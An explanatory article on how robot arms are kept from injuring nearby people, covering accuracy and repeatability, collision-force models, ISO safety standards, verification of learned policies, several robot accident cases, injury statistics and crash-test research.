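# How robots are kept from injuring people nearby: the accuracy required and how it is verified

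## What must be controlled, and what counts as proof

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links that motors turn relative to one another, with a gripper or tool at the end. Factories have traditionally kept such arms inside fences. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a class of lighter arms with rounded edges that has emerged over the past two decades. These arms are built to work unfenced beside people, where contact may happen on purpose or by accident. Safety here means keeping the machine from injuring anyone within its reach, and being able to show that it will not before anyone stands next to it.

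A robot arm at an assembly bench lifts a steel bracket out of a tray, swings it across the bench and holds it out to a worker, who bolts it to a housing. A minute later the arm brings the next one. Here, "manipulator" means the arm and its gripper together, although the official vocabulary counts the gripper separately. Most days nothing goes wrong. But the gripper might come two centimetres too far forward and hit the worker's knuckles. The worker might reach in while the arm is still swinging, or rest a hand on the housing where the gripper is about to arrive. The bracket also has sharp edges that could cut the worker.

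### Accuracy and repeatability

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines accuracy and repeatability in measurable terms in the draft of its robot vocabulary, ISO 8373. A tester sends the arm to one commanded pose (a position plus an orientation) many times from the same direction. Accuracy is the difference between the commanded pose and the average of the poses the arm attained. Repeatability is how closely the attained poses agree with one another. An arm that stops 7 mm to the left every time is therefore highly repeatable but inaccurate.

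Industrial arms tend to return to the same position more precisely than they reach a specified one. Boschetti and Sinico (2025), in *A novel step-by-step procedure for the kinematic calibration of robots*, note that manufacturers rarely state an accuracy figure and that the error can reach some millimetres. Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, measured the error on a KUKA KR30, which has a stated repeatability of 0.06 mm. They sent the arm to several thousand poses and recorded the tool's true position with a laser tracker. When they had located only the base and the tool, the tool was on average about 7.6 mm from where the arm's nominal geometry placed it, more than a hundred times the stated repeatability. Correcting the model for the real dimensions of the links cut the average error to 0.10 mm. Also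 accounting for the arm bending under its own weight, the metal expanding with temperature and unevenness in the gears reduced it to 0.027 mm. However, the arm was warm and standing still for these measurements, and it approached every pose from the same side. The error will probably be larger while an arm is moving.

Repeatability is enough if a technician moved the gripper to the handover point and stored that position, because the arm only has to return to it. Accuracy also matters if someone typed in the coordinates or a camera system computes them for each bracket.

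A 7.6 mm positioning error affects a worker's safety mainly where a gap is tight, such as a space between gripper and housing meant to leave room for a finger. It also matters where a separate safety check uses the same flawed geometry to calculate the arm's distance from a person. The error has almost no effect on how hard the arm hits a hand in its path.

### What decides how bad a contact is

The usual model of a collision, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step, has three parts: a mass for the robot, a mass for the part of the body it hits, and a spring between them that stands for the skin and flesh. The robot arrives at speed v and compresses the spring, and the force peaks at the instant when both masses are moving at the same speed. Solving for that peak gives:

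F = v × √(k × m), with m = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

Here k is the stiffness of the flesh, m_R the robot's mass and m_H the mass of the body part. Doubling the speed doubles the peak force, while doubling the robot's mass raises it by at most 41 percent, and by less if the body part is light enough to be knocked aside. The model is crude (one dimension, a linear spring, no energy lost), but it shows why robot safety depends so much on speed.

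The robot's mass in this formula is its effective mass rather than the weight of the arm. This is the mass a person would feel at that point and in that direction, and it changes with the arm's pose. If someone pushes sideways on the gripper of an outstretched arm, the joints swing fairly easily. If they push straight back along the line of the arm, no joint can turn, so it is like pushing on a post. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports impact forces for two arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, at various positions and speeds, and uses effective mass to explain the pattern. ISO's 2016 specification for shared workspaces approximates effective mass by adding the payload to half the mass of the moving parts. Zanella and colleagues point out that this overstates the effective mass in some poses, which slows the arm unnecessarily, and understates it in others,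 which is potentially unsafe.

Contact area must also be controlled, because pressure is force divided by area. A 100-newton push from the edge of a steel bracket puts far more pressure on the body than the same push from a broad, rounded surface. Manufacturers round off their arms for this reason, but a customer can undo that protection by attaching a narrow gripper or having the arm carry something sharp.

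A robot also takes time to stop. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres during a reaction time of a tenth of a second, before it begins to brake. The braking distance is additional, and it grows with the square of the speed if the deceleration is constant. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and stopping distance in the part that covers the robot itself (ISO, 2025).

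Finally, any system meant to stop the arm before it reaches someone has to locate that person, and its estimate will be somewhat off. If a camera places the worker's hand five centimetres from where it really is, that error uses up five centimetres of the reserve. An error of a few millimetres in the arm's own position is small by comparison.

### Kinds of contact

Engineers sort contacts by how long they last and by whether the body part can recoil. Transient contact is the first half second or less of a collision, when the force peaks. Quasi-static contact is the sustained pressing that can follow. In free contact the body part can recoil, as when the gripper hits a hand hanging in the air. In clamped contact something behind the body part stops it from recoiling, as when the hand is lying on the housing.

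The two distinctions are easy to confuse. A clamped forearm also takes an initial blow, which is harder than the blow to a free forearm at the same speed. Since the clamped forearm cannot recoil, it behaves as if its mass were infinite, and m in the formula becomes the whole effective mass of the robot. ISO assigns a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, so if the robot's effective mass is 4 kg, the peak force on a clamped forearm is about 1.7 times the peak on a free one. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) merges the two distinctions when it describes ISO's 2016 specification as having only two scenarios, transient contact ("not clamped") and quasi-static contact ("clamped").

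The force in that clamped case also peaks quickly, roughly a hundredth of a second after first touch, assuming a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a value that the soft-skin experiments took from ISO. A controller can do little in that time, so the speed and effective mass before contact largely determine the force of the first impact. Reaction time matters afterwards, when the arm either backs off or keeps pressing.

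There are two main ways to run a workspace that people and robots share. Power and force limiting keeps any contact below set limits of force, pressure or energy. ISO took these limits largely from a study of when volunteers began to feel pain. This method permits touch, so it suits the moment when the worker takes hold of the bracket. Speed and separation monitoring tracks the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the arm before that person can reach it. This lets the arm swing quickly across the bench while the worker stands back, but it doesn't work for the handover, when the worker's hand has to come to the gripper.

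### Safety functions and performance levels

Both methods depend on a speed limit that holds and a stop that works, even if a cable breaks. A safety function is a protective task that the control system performs, and its failure would raise the risk of injury. *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide to the standard ISO 13849 from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), gives examples such as halting the drives when someone opens a guard door, or keeping a motor below a set speed. The parts that carry out a safety function usually form a chain in which a sensor detects something, a logic unit processes the signal, and an actuator switches the power. One dangerous fault in the chain can disable the function, so designers add up the failure rates of all the parts.

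The sum helps to decide the performance level, a grade from a to e. DGUV lists the ranges:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

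Level d therefore allows between one in ten million and one in a million dangerous failures per hour. For a company with 1,000 arms that each run 2,000 hours a year, that is somewhere between one failure in five years and two failures a year across the whole fleet. A dangerous failure is not yet an injury, since someone also has to be in the way at the time. (Older editions of the standard called this number a probability. The 2023 edition calls it an average frequency, and DGUV says that the new name changes nothing technical.)

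The level a function needs depends on how bad the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. At the bench, a steel arm with a sharp bracket could do lasting harm. Exposure counts as frequent at once every fifteen minutes, and the worker reaches in every minute. The function therefore needs level d if the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to pull back, and level e if it doesn't. DGUV also arrives at level e for a paper-cutting guillotine with a hand-fed blade.

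These grades have an important limit for robots that run on learned software, because the failure rate covers only random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks or a sensor that dies. Design mistakes are a separate category, and DGUV notes that software faults make up a large proportion of them. The standard sets no failure rate for design mistakes but requires careful working methods, with stricter ones for higher levels. It also covers only the safety-related parts of the control system, as ISO (2023) states in the introduction to the current edition of ISO 13849-1. The program that decides how to carry the bracket across the bench therefore needs no performance level, provided that the functions that guard the worker do not depend on it.

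### Verification, validation and certification

Suppose the builder of the cell sets a speed limit of 250 mm per second, the figure in ISO's draft vocabulary for an arm at reduced speed. Verification means checking that the machine meets its specification. An engineer measures the gripper's speed, disconnects a sensor to see whether the arm stops, and compares the performance level each safety function achieves with the level it needs. Validation means checking that the machine is safe in the use it is meant for. ISO's definitions of the two are nearly identical and both require objective evidence, but validation concerns the requirements of "a specific intended use".

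A machine can pass the first check and fail the second if its electronics work perfectly but its safety function is the wrong one. For example, the arm may never exceed 250 mm per second and still drive the edge of a bracket into a hand on the housing, because whoever wrote the specification considered only a bare gripper and a hand in mid-air.

For the same reason, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the part of ISO 10218 that covers whole installations. Only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the workpiece and the program as well as the arm. If the same robot handles a foam block instead of the steel bracket, it is part of a different application, and the answer about its safety is different too.

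In certification, an independent body examines the evidence, sometimes runs its own tests, and attests that the machine meets a named standard. The certificate applies only to the configuration the body examined, and its strength as proof depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

### Programmed and learned control

This evidence is easiest to collect when engineers know the arm's movements in advance. A programmed arm follows a task program, which is a set of motion instructions that someone wrote or taught for one job. Before production starts, a technician can run the program and watch where the arm goes, a step ISO calls program verification. After that, the arm passes through the same positions at the same speeds every cycle, to within its repeatability. An engineer can find the point where the gripper comes closest to the housing, or where the effective mass is highest, and put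 a force gauge there. Programmed arms sometimes adjust their path to sensor readings, but a programmer wrote the rule for the adjustment and someone else can read it.

A learned policy is a neural network, trained on data or by trial and error, that turns sensor readings into robot movements. No one programs its path in advance. The movement depends on the camera image, so it changes with how the bracket lies in the tray, and possibly with the light or the colour of the worker's sleeve. A force test on one run therefore doesn't verify later runs, because with the next bracket the arm may swing wider or arrive in a pose with twice the effective mass, and the gauge will have been in the wrong place during the test.

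That leaves two kinds of evidence. One comes from putting limits around the policy that hold whatever movement it produces, and verifying those limits. The analysis then has to cover every pose and speed the limits allow, rather than the single path of a programmed arm, and the robot usually has to move more slowly. The other comes from running the policy many times and counting the failures, which works for common failures but is impractical for rare ones. If an arm runs for some number of hours without a dangerous failure, the true rate is below about three divided by that number, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million per hour, the upper edge of level d, would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 arms running day and night for a year. The result would also apply only to the version of the policy that ran, in conditions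 like those of the trial.

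## Accidents with robots, and what failed in each

A trial long enough to reveal rare failures would take years, but robots have been injuring people in ordinary use for decades. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) dates the first robot-related death in the United States to 1979. An arm that retrieved parts in a car plant struck a worker and continued its cycle, and nobody found the worker for half an hour.

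Accident records are mostly short, and many leave out the cause. They can still help show whether the arm moved wrongly in each case, or moved as instructed while its controller lacked correct information about where the person was.

### A worker inside a running cell (United States, 2018)

On 29 March 2018 a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell, the work area around a group of robots, to adjust a sensor. The worker wanted to watch the robots move and confirm the problem was gone, so told the operator to restart the equipment. Three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third cycle the worker entered the pod of one of them. The robot's arm came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull, and the worker died.

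This account comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, through The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. It omits the company's name, the location, why the worker went in, and what should have stopped the robot when someone entered.

The pod may have had no device for detecting a person, or the device may have failed or been bypassed. Or the worker may never have left the pod after adjusting the sensor. In that case a switch on the gate would not have helped, because it detects only that the gate has opened. In any case, the robot was running automatically with a person in reach, and its controller continued as if the pod were empty.

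OSHA describes a very similar accident in its technical manual. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then gave the signal to resume, and the arm struck the worker. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider lockout/tagout among the possible causes. In lockout, workers cut the power and secure the switch with their own padlocks so nobody else can turn the machine back on.

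Lockout would have protected the worker in 2018 during the adjustment, but not during the check afterwards, when the robots had to move. OSHA requires a robot to be in manual mode when someone works inside the cell with the power on. Under the guidance for programming in that mode, the programmer must have control of the robot, and it should move at no more than 250 mm per second. At that speed an arm takes two seconds to travel half a metre, which gives most people time to step back. The worker could also have watched the third cycle from outside the cell.

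Limits on the arm's force might not have prevented this death. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* that the safety thresholds in ISO 10218-2 come from blunt impacts and do not extend to edged or pointed contact. The probe on the jig was pointed, and it was not part of the robot.

Procedures that rely on people remembering them also fail. OSHRC, the federal commission that hears disputes over OSHA's citations, describes a death in 2016 at Ajin, a car-parts manufacturer. Employees were meant to hang personal locks on a cell's open gate before entering, to keep the gate open and the robots without power. That day nobody, including the supervisors, hung a lock. A robot started up and crushed a woman against another piece of equipment, and she died the next morning.

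According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, someone at Tesla's factory in Austin forgot to switch off one of three robots, and it pinned a software engineer until another worker pressed the emergency stop. Witnesses said metal claws dug into the engineer's back and arm, but the official report listed a cut to the left hand.

### A broken finger at a chess tournament (Moscow, 2022)

In July 2022 a robot arm was playing chess against a seven-year-old boy at the Moscow Chess Open. In the video, as The Washington Times (2022) describes it, the arm removed a piece from the board, and the boy quickly moved one of his own onto the same square. The arm went for the new piece and closed its gripper on the boy's finger. Freeing him took about 15 seconds. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) reports that four adults rushed in. The boy's finger was broken, but he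 returned the next day and finished the tournament in a cast.

Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, which had rented the robot, said that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws" and that the boy had failed to give the robot time to respond (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). His explanation is a guess by an interested party, and the video can't show what the robot's sensors registered.

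A chess robot can play a whole game using only the positions of the pieces and whose turn it is. The robot in this accident probably had no information about its opponent's hands. If so, safety depended on the opponent keeping out of the way until the arm had finished moving, and a seven-year-old can't be relied on to do that.

A light beam across the board, or a camera, that stopped the arm whenever a hand was over the squares would have made the injury much less likely. So would a weaker gripper. A chess piece weighs perhaps 50 grams, and two rubber-tipped fingers can hold it with a force of about one newton each. Even several times that force would not break a child's finger. It is unclear whether the grip alone broke the bone, since the arm's movement or the struggle to free the boy may have contributed, but a gripper that weak would have let him pull free.

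### A man reportedly taken for a box (South Korea, 2023)

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an employee of a company that installs industrial robots was at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, in the south of South Korea, to check whether a machine was working properly. It was one of two machines that stacked boxes of bell peppers and other vegetables on pallets. According to the police account in The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), the machine grabbed the man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries.

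The case became famous for a detail reported within a day. The Malaysian Insight's *S. Korean man killed by industrial robot* (2023) carried a report from the South Korean agency Yonhap, which cited police as saying that the robot "appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box". The claim is therefore an early police impression that reached most readers third-hand, and many headlines omitted the word "appeared".

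It may also overstate what the robot can do. An arm that stacks boxes may need only a signal that something has arrived at the pick-up point. If any object can trip the sensor, a man leaning over the belt, or a box in his hands, would start the same cycle. In that case nothing malfunctioned, and the robot did not classify the man as a box or as anything else. The reports don't establish which version is right.

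The man was inspecting the robot's sensor at the time. motoring.co.za's *Industrial robot crushes man to death after confusing him for box* (2023) reports that the test run was originally scheduled for 6 November, the day before the death. A sensor under test can't also be the protection for the person testing it. Cutting the power would have prevented the death, as would using manual mode at low speed if the arm had to move. For normal production, the plant needed a separate device that detects people and stops the arm whatever the box sensor registers.

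In March of the same year as the Goseong death, a robot crushed and seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a car-parts factory in Gunsan. In 2022, another robot killed a worker at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

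### A dancing humanoid and a child's face (Shaanxi, 2026)

The fourth case involves a humanoid robot that was dancing at a shopping mall in the Chinese province of Shaanxi on 21 March 2026. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that it was doing twirls and kicks inside a cordoned-off area when its outstretched arm hit a young boy in the face. Handlers pulled the robot away while it continued its routine. It appears to have been a G1, a model made by the Chinese company Unitree that weighs about 35 kg. Infobae reports that the arm also grazed a second child. It is not clear how badly the boy was hurt.

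The cause is not established either. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, attributes the blow to a failure to detect the child and to "AI malfunction", but an AI model wrote that summary. A robot can play back a fixed dance without detecting anyone, and this one kept dancing after it hit the child, which suggests that nothing in the routine depended on the audience.

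The simplest prevention is a cordon set farther out than the robot can reach from any spot it might step or stumble to before a handler stops it. An automatic stop when someone comes close would also help, but cutting the power to a standing humanoid makes it fall, possibly onto that person.

After the accident in Shaanxi, organisers elsewhere still let humanoids perform close to children. On 1 June a humanoid, again probably a G1, kicked a boy in the abdomen at a scenic area in Xinjiang. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, records that it was performing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. Later that summer a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration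 in China* (2026). The family and the museum operator settled.

### What the US injury figures add

These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show what usually happens. The United States has a larger collection, because employers there must report amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions to OSHA. Sanders and colleagues (*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, 2024) searched these severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots.

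| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

An amputated finger is a worse injury than the broken finger in Moscow. Kirschner and colleagues use a scale that counts a fracture as reversible (S2) and an amputation as irreversible (S3), one step below death. Sanders and colleagues conclude that workplaces need both guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. A scanner set to detect a whole body near the robot may miss a worker who reaches in from outside its zone.

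Layne's study of deaths gives the clearest figures on what people were doing when accidents happened. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 in the national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person. Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in 24 of the 41 cases (59 percent). Of the 17 cases that specified the kind of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. OSHA cites older studies from Sweden and Japan with a similar pattern. Its *Accident Search Results* also include a leg broken during a sensor adjustment in August 2020.

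Sensor work is dangerous because it brings a person into the robot's reach and changes the signal that triggers the robot's movement. Fences raise the share of deaths that occur during maintenance because they keep most people away during normal production.

The share of deaths that involved maintenance rose from 42 percent in the first half of the period Layne studied to 73 percent in the second. Some of that rise may be due to the much longer descriptions the census allowed from 2011 on, which are more likely to mention maintenance.

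*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85 percent of which involved no more than seven days off work. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts. The annual number of claims fell by 51 percent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards helped, which is plausible, but better technology or changes in employment could also explain the decline.

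In 202 of the Ohio claims the robot had no power at all. Those injuries can't have resulted from anything its controller did.

### Were these failures of precision?

After the Goseong death, the organisation that owns the plant called for a "precise and safe" system (McShane, 2023, *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box*). One way to test whether poor precision was the problem is to imagine each accident with an arm that has no positioning error.

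| Accident | Did the arm go where its program sent it? | What the controller lacked or misread |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Apparently, since two normal cycles came first | Any sign that a person was in the pod |
| Moscow, 2022 | Apparently, to the square with the new piece | The finger on that piece |
| South Korea, 2023 | Probably, to the pick-up point | The difference between a box and a man, or whether anyone was there |
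| Shaanxi, 2026 | Unclear | Probably any information about the audience |

In the first three accidents, a perfectly accurate arm would almost certainly have done the same harm. The industrial arm described earlier was off by 7.6 mm on average before calibration, and removing an error of that size would have moved the blow in the 2018 case by less than the width of a finger. Greater accuracy would not have helped the boy in Moscow either, because the gripper was already accurate enough to close on a chess piece.

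The accidents need different remedies, though, because the controllers failed to recognize a person for different reasons. In 2018 the controller apparently had no information about the person, so the remedy is a device that supplies it or a rule that keeps people out. In Goseong a sensor did respond to something, but the controller acted as if a box had arrived. More sensors of the same kind would not fix that. The plant's owner had a point if "precise" means better at telling people from boxes.

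The Shaanxi accident is the hardest to judge. NDTV describes a programmed routine, which suggests that the dance took the arm through the place where the boy stood. Infobae describes an unexpected turn towards the front row, which suggests that the robot left its intended path. Both could be true, because a walking robot's small slips add up with each step, whereas an arm bolted to the floor starts every cycle from the same place. By the end of a dance, the robot may be facing the wrong way or standing half a metre closer to the crowd than in rehearsal. That would be a failure of precision on a scale of decimetres, although a wider cordon would have allowed for it.

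Robots also sometimes move incorrectly. OSHA lists software errors, electromagnetic interference and worn parts as sources of dangerous movement, and notes that a faulty component can change a robot's speed without warning. However, accident reports often call a movement "unexpected" when the robot moved as designed and the person did not expect it. In one of OSHA's examples, a robot working as intended struck a worker who may not have known its program.

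The injury statistics don't show how common real movement errors are. The Ohio claims describe each accident in one to three sentences, and for 352 of them Suresh and colleagues could not determine whether the robot had power. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed reports. Data from the robot would also help. Controllers of industrial arms continuously compare the commanded position with the measured one, so a log of the last few seconds before an accident would often show whether the arm had strayed, if the employer kept it and investigators published it.

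## Crash tests: what a moving robot arm does to a body

Accident reports rarely record how fast a robot arm was moving or how hard it hit, so researchers have to stage collisions to measure this. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) had built a light robot arm for direct contact with people. To find out what it would do in an unexpected collision, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) drove it into a crash-test dummy at the crash-test centre of the ADAC, Germany's automobile club. They reported the tests in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*.

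### Robots in a car-crash laboratory

The arm weighs 14 kg and reaches 1.1 metres. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) report that it struck the head of a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. They chose a pose that combined high speed with a fairly large effective mass, about 4 kg.

Their main measure was the head injury criterion (HIC), which car-safety engineers use to separate life-threatening blows from survivable ones. It is calculated from the acceleration of the head:

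HIC = the largest value of T × A^2.5 over all time windows

T is the length of the window in seconds, and A is the head's average acceleration during it, in multiples of gravity (g). In the version DLR used, the window lasts at most 36 milliseconds. The exponent gives a short, violent jolt far more weight than a long, gentle push. An average of 60 g over 36 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 1,000. On the scale used by Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, that means a 20 percent chance of serious injury, while a HIC of 650 means a 5 percent chance.

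Two research groups applied the criterion to robots in 2004 but entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. Because the criterion raises acceleration to a power, that mistake makes the result about 300 times too large.

With the right units, every measure for the dummy's head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of Euro NCAP's best category when the light arm hit it. The arm then hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 on the head, without causing any injury. Speed helps explain the low values. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 metres per second, and at 2 metres per second the same mass carries a twenty-fifth of the energy.

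### Why weight stops mattering, until something traps the head

DLR next tested three industrial arms made by KUKA, the heaviest weighing 2,350 kg. Certified crash tests are expensive, so the team used its own mock-up of the dummy's head. It later returned to the ADAC's standard equipment to check its earlier claims, in *The "DLR Crash Report"* (2009). The heaviest arm reached a HIC of 135 at 2.9 metres per second and 246 at 3.7, so a 28 percent increase in speed raised the HIC by 82 percent. The estimated chance of serious injury was 1.2 percent at the lower speed and 3.6 percent at the higher.

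Even a robot that weighs more than a large car is not deadly at every speed. The peak force of a collision depends on the effective masses of the robot and the head, combined in a formula whose result can never exceed the mass of the head. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that an effective mass of about 17 kg already produces 90 percent of the force that an infinitely heavy robot would. They compare this to a person running into a wall at 2 metres per second, which hurts, but equally so whatever the weight of the building behind the wall.

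This holds only while the head can move away. Haddadin and colleagues also simulated impacts with the head or chest pinned against something, using the braking behaviour of the real robots. The table compares those results with the free case. The percentages come from the collision formula with a 4 kg head, and the last two columns come from the simulations at 2 metres per second.

| Robot | Weight | Effective mass | Free head: share of the greatest possible force | Clamped upper jaw: force | Clamped chest: compression |
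|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR light arm | 14 kg | about 4 kg | 71% | 1.2 kN | 14 mm |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 12 kg | 87% | 2.2 kN | 31 mm |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 67 kg | 97% | 5.1 kN | 66 mm |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | almost 100% | 23.6 kN | 228 mm |

From the lightest arm to the heaviest, the force on a free head rises by a factor of 1.4, and the force on a clamped jaw by a factor of 20. The jaw breaks at about 0.66 kN. All four arms exceed that at 2 metres per second, but the lightest stays just under it at 1 metre per second. A chest compression of 228 mm is roughly the whole depth of an adult's chest, so the model can't be accurate at that point, but the impact it describes would be fatal.

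The brakes hardly reduce the force. Without braking, the formula for a clamped body part predicts a force 22 times higher for the heaviest arm than for the lightest, close to the factor of 20 in the simulation.

A low HIC doesn't rule out a broken face either. Haddadin and colleagues estimate that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, even if the head is free to move, and that the forehead withstands up to about 2 metres per second. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume the stiffest bone in the literature. In drop tests on cadaver heads, forehead fractures were unusual below 50 joules, but the model predicts one at 10 joules. Haddadin and colleagues conclude that the HIC is the wrong measure for robots, and that contact force is a better guide to the injuries a robot is likely to cause.

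### Why stopping after contact comes too late

The DLR arm has a torque sensor in every joint, and its controller can use them to detect a collision. But according to the collision model, the first force peak comes too early for the controller to react.

When the arm hit the dummy's head at 2 metres per second in the crash tests, the force rose and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds. The joints are slightly flexible, so the shock took time to travel back through the arm, and the torque at the joint began to rise only when the force peak at the head was nearly over.

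Haddadin and colleagues then removed the sensing delay by putting an accelerometer at the point of impact and having the controller switch over within a millisecond. The injury measures did not change, because the motors could not take the energy out of the arm quickly enough. By a rough calculation, stopping an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 2 metres per second in 5 milliseconds takes an average force of 1,600 newtons. The arm can lift about its own weight, which is roughly 140 newtons.

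More flexible joints don't help in such a collision either. The joints are already flexible enough to keep the motors' inertia out of the first few milliseconds, so only the inertia of the moving links affects the head. (With a softer body part such as the arm, the contact lasts longer and more flexible joints might help.) Padding does help because it lowers the stiffness in the formula, and cutting the stiffness to a quarter halves the peak force.

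Collision detection is much more useful when the arm presses slowly. Even a light arm can press very hard when it is almost straight, because its joints turn a long way while the gripper hardly moves, as in a nutcracker. A straightening arm could break the jaw of someone whose head is trapped in front of it, even if the impact itself was gentle. In DLR's analysis of a rigid arm without detection, the danger began 27 cm before the arm was fully straight. With a detector that reacted at 10 percent of the maximum joint torque, it began about 2 cm before. In a more detailed simulation with a 2 percent threshold, the force stayed below the jaw's breaking point throughout.

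### Edges and points

The DLR crash tests used blunt impactors, but a factory robot often holds something sharp. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) cites measurements in which a knife pierced bare skin at an average of 76.5 newtons. The robot standard of the time accepted a static force of up to 150 newtons as one way to make an arm safe near people, so a robot holding a knife could have met that condition and still stabbed someone.

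There was very little data on how edges and corners injure hands in collisions at robot speeds. For *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues collected some by dropping weights onto dead animal tissue. They used pig dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, because their structure resembles that of a human finger, and chicken drumsticks for comparison. The weights ranged from about 0.5 to 8 kg and landed at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The striking end of each weight was a straight 90-degree wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet 1.5 mm thick, all made of aluminium. The team recorded 351 impacts on pig claws and 117 on drumsticks, all clamped contacts.

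The team concluded that a clamped hand could avoid being cut at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, and at up to 1 metre per second if the effective mass was low enough. In a later paper they interpreted the same data less optimistically. Impacts that left only an imprint had mostly involved less than 4 kg, and speeds of 0.25 metres per second and above easily cut the skin. More severe injuries required higher speeds, and the sheet damaged bone above 1 metre per second with a weight of 2.6 kg.

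They also tested the results on a real robot, in a pose that gave it an effective mass of less than 2 kg. It drove a Phillips screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second, and then the edge of an electronics board at 0.2 metres per second, into pig claws fixed against a wooden wall. None of the 29 hits on bone cut the skin, although 21 left an imprint.

These speeds are low enough to affect how a factory works. At 0.1 metres per second, an arm takes five seconds to move half a metre.

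### How much more a free hand can take

*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports 720 free-contact impacts between two pendulums. One carried a piece of pig's foot and represented a person's arm, with an effective mass of 2.6 or 6.4 kg. The other carried the metal shapes and represented a robot of 3 to 9 kg. The table gives the share of impacts that cut the skin when the robot's speed stayed below each limit, with a range where the two arm masses gave different results.

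| Shape | Up to 2 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 20–32% | 0–8% | 0% |
| Pointed corner | 54–63% | 25–32% | 0–17% |
| Sheet | 40–41% | 6% | 0% |

The pendulum was least accurate at the lowest speeds. Impacts intended to be at 0.25 metres per second averaged 0.34, because the pendulum was hard to control over such a small swing.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, cite the pendulum study for the claim that critical skin injuries occur at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamped contact. In the study itself, Kirschner and colleagues made the much weaker claim that the masses and speeds that caused injury were more than double those in the clamped tests. They advised against comparing the forces because the sensors differed.

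The larger figure, a factor of 5 to 20, is hard to reconcile with the experiments. The clamped tests started at 0.2 metres per second and the free tests ended at 2 metres per second, so the speeds tested could show a ratio of ten at most. The simple collision formula gives a ratio between about 1.2 and 2.1 for the masses involved. If the larger figure referred to energy instead of speed, the speed ratio would be 2.2 to 4.5, which would fit "more than double". This explanation is only a guess, but a designer would be safer assuming a factor of two.

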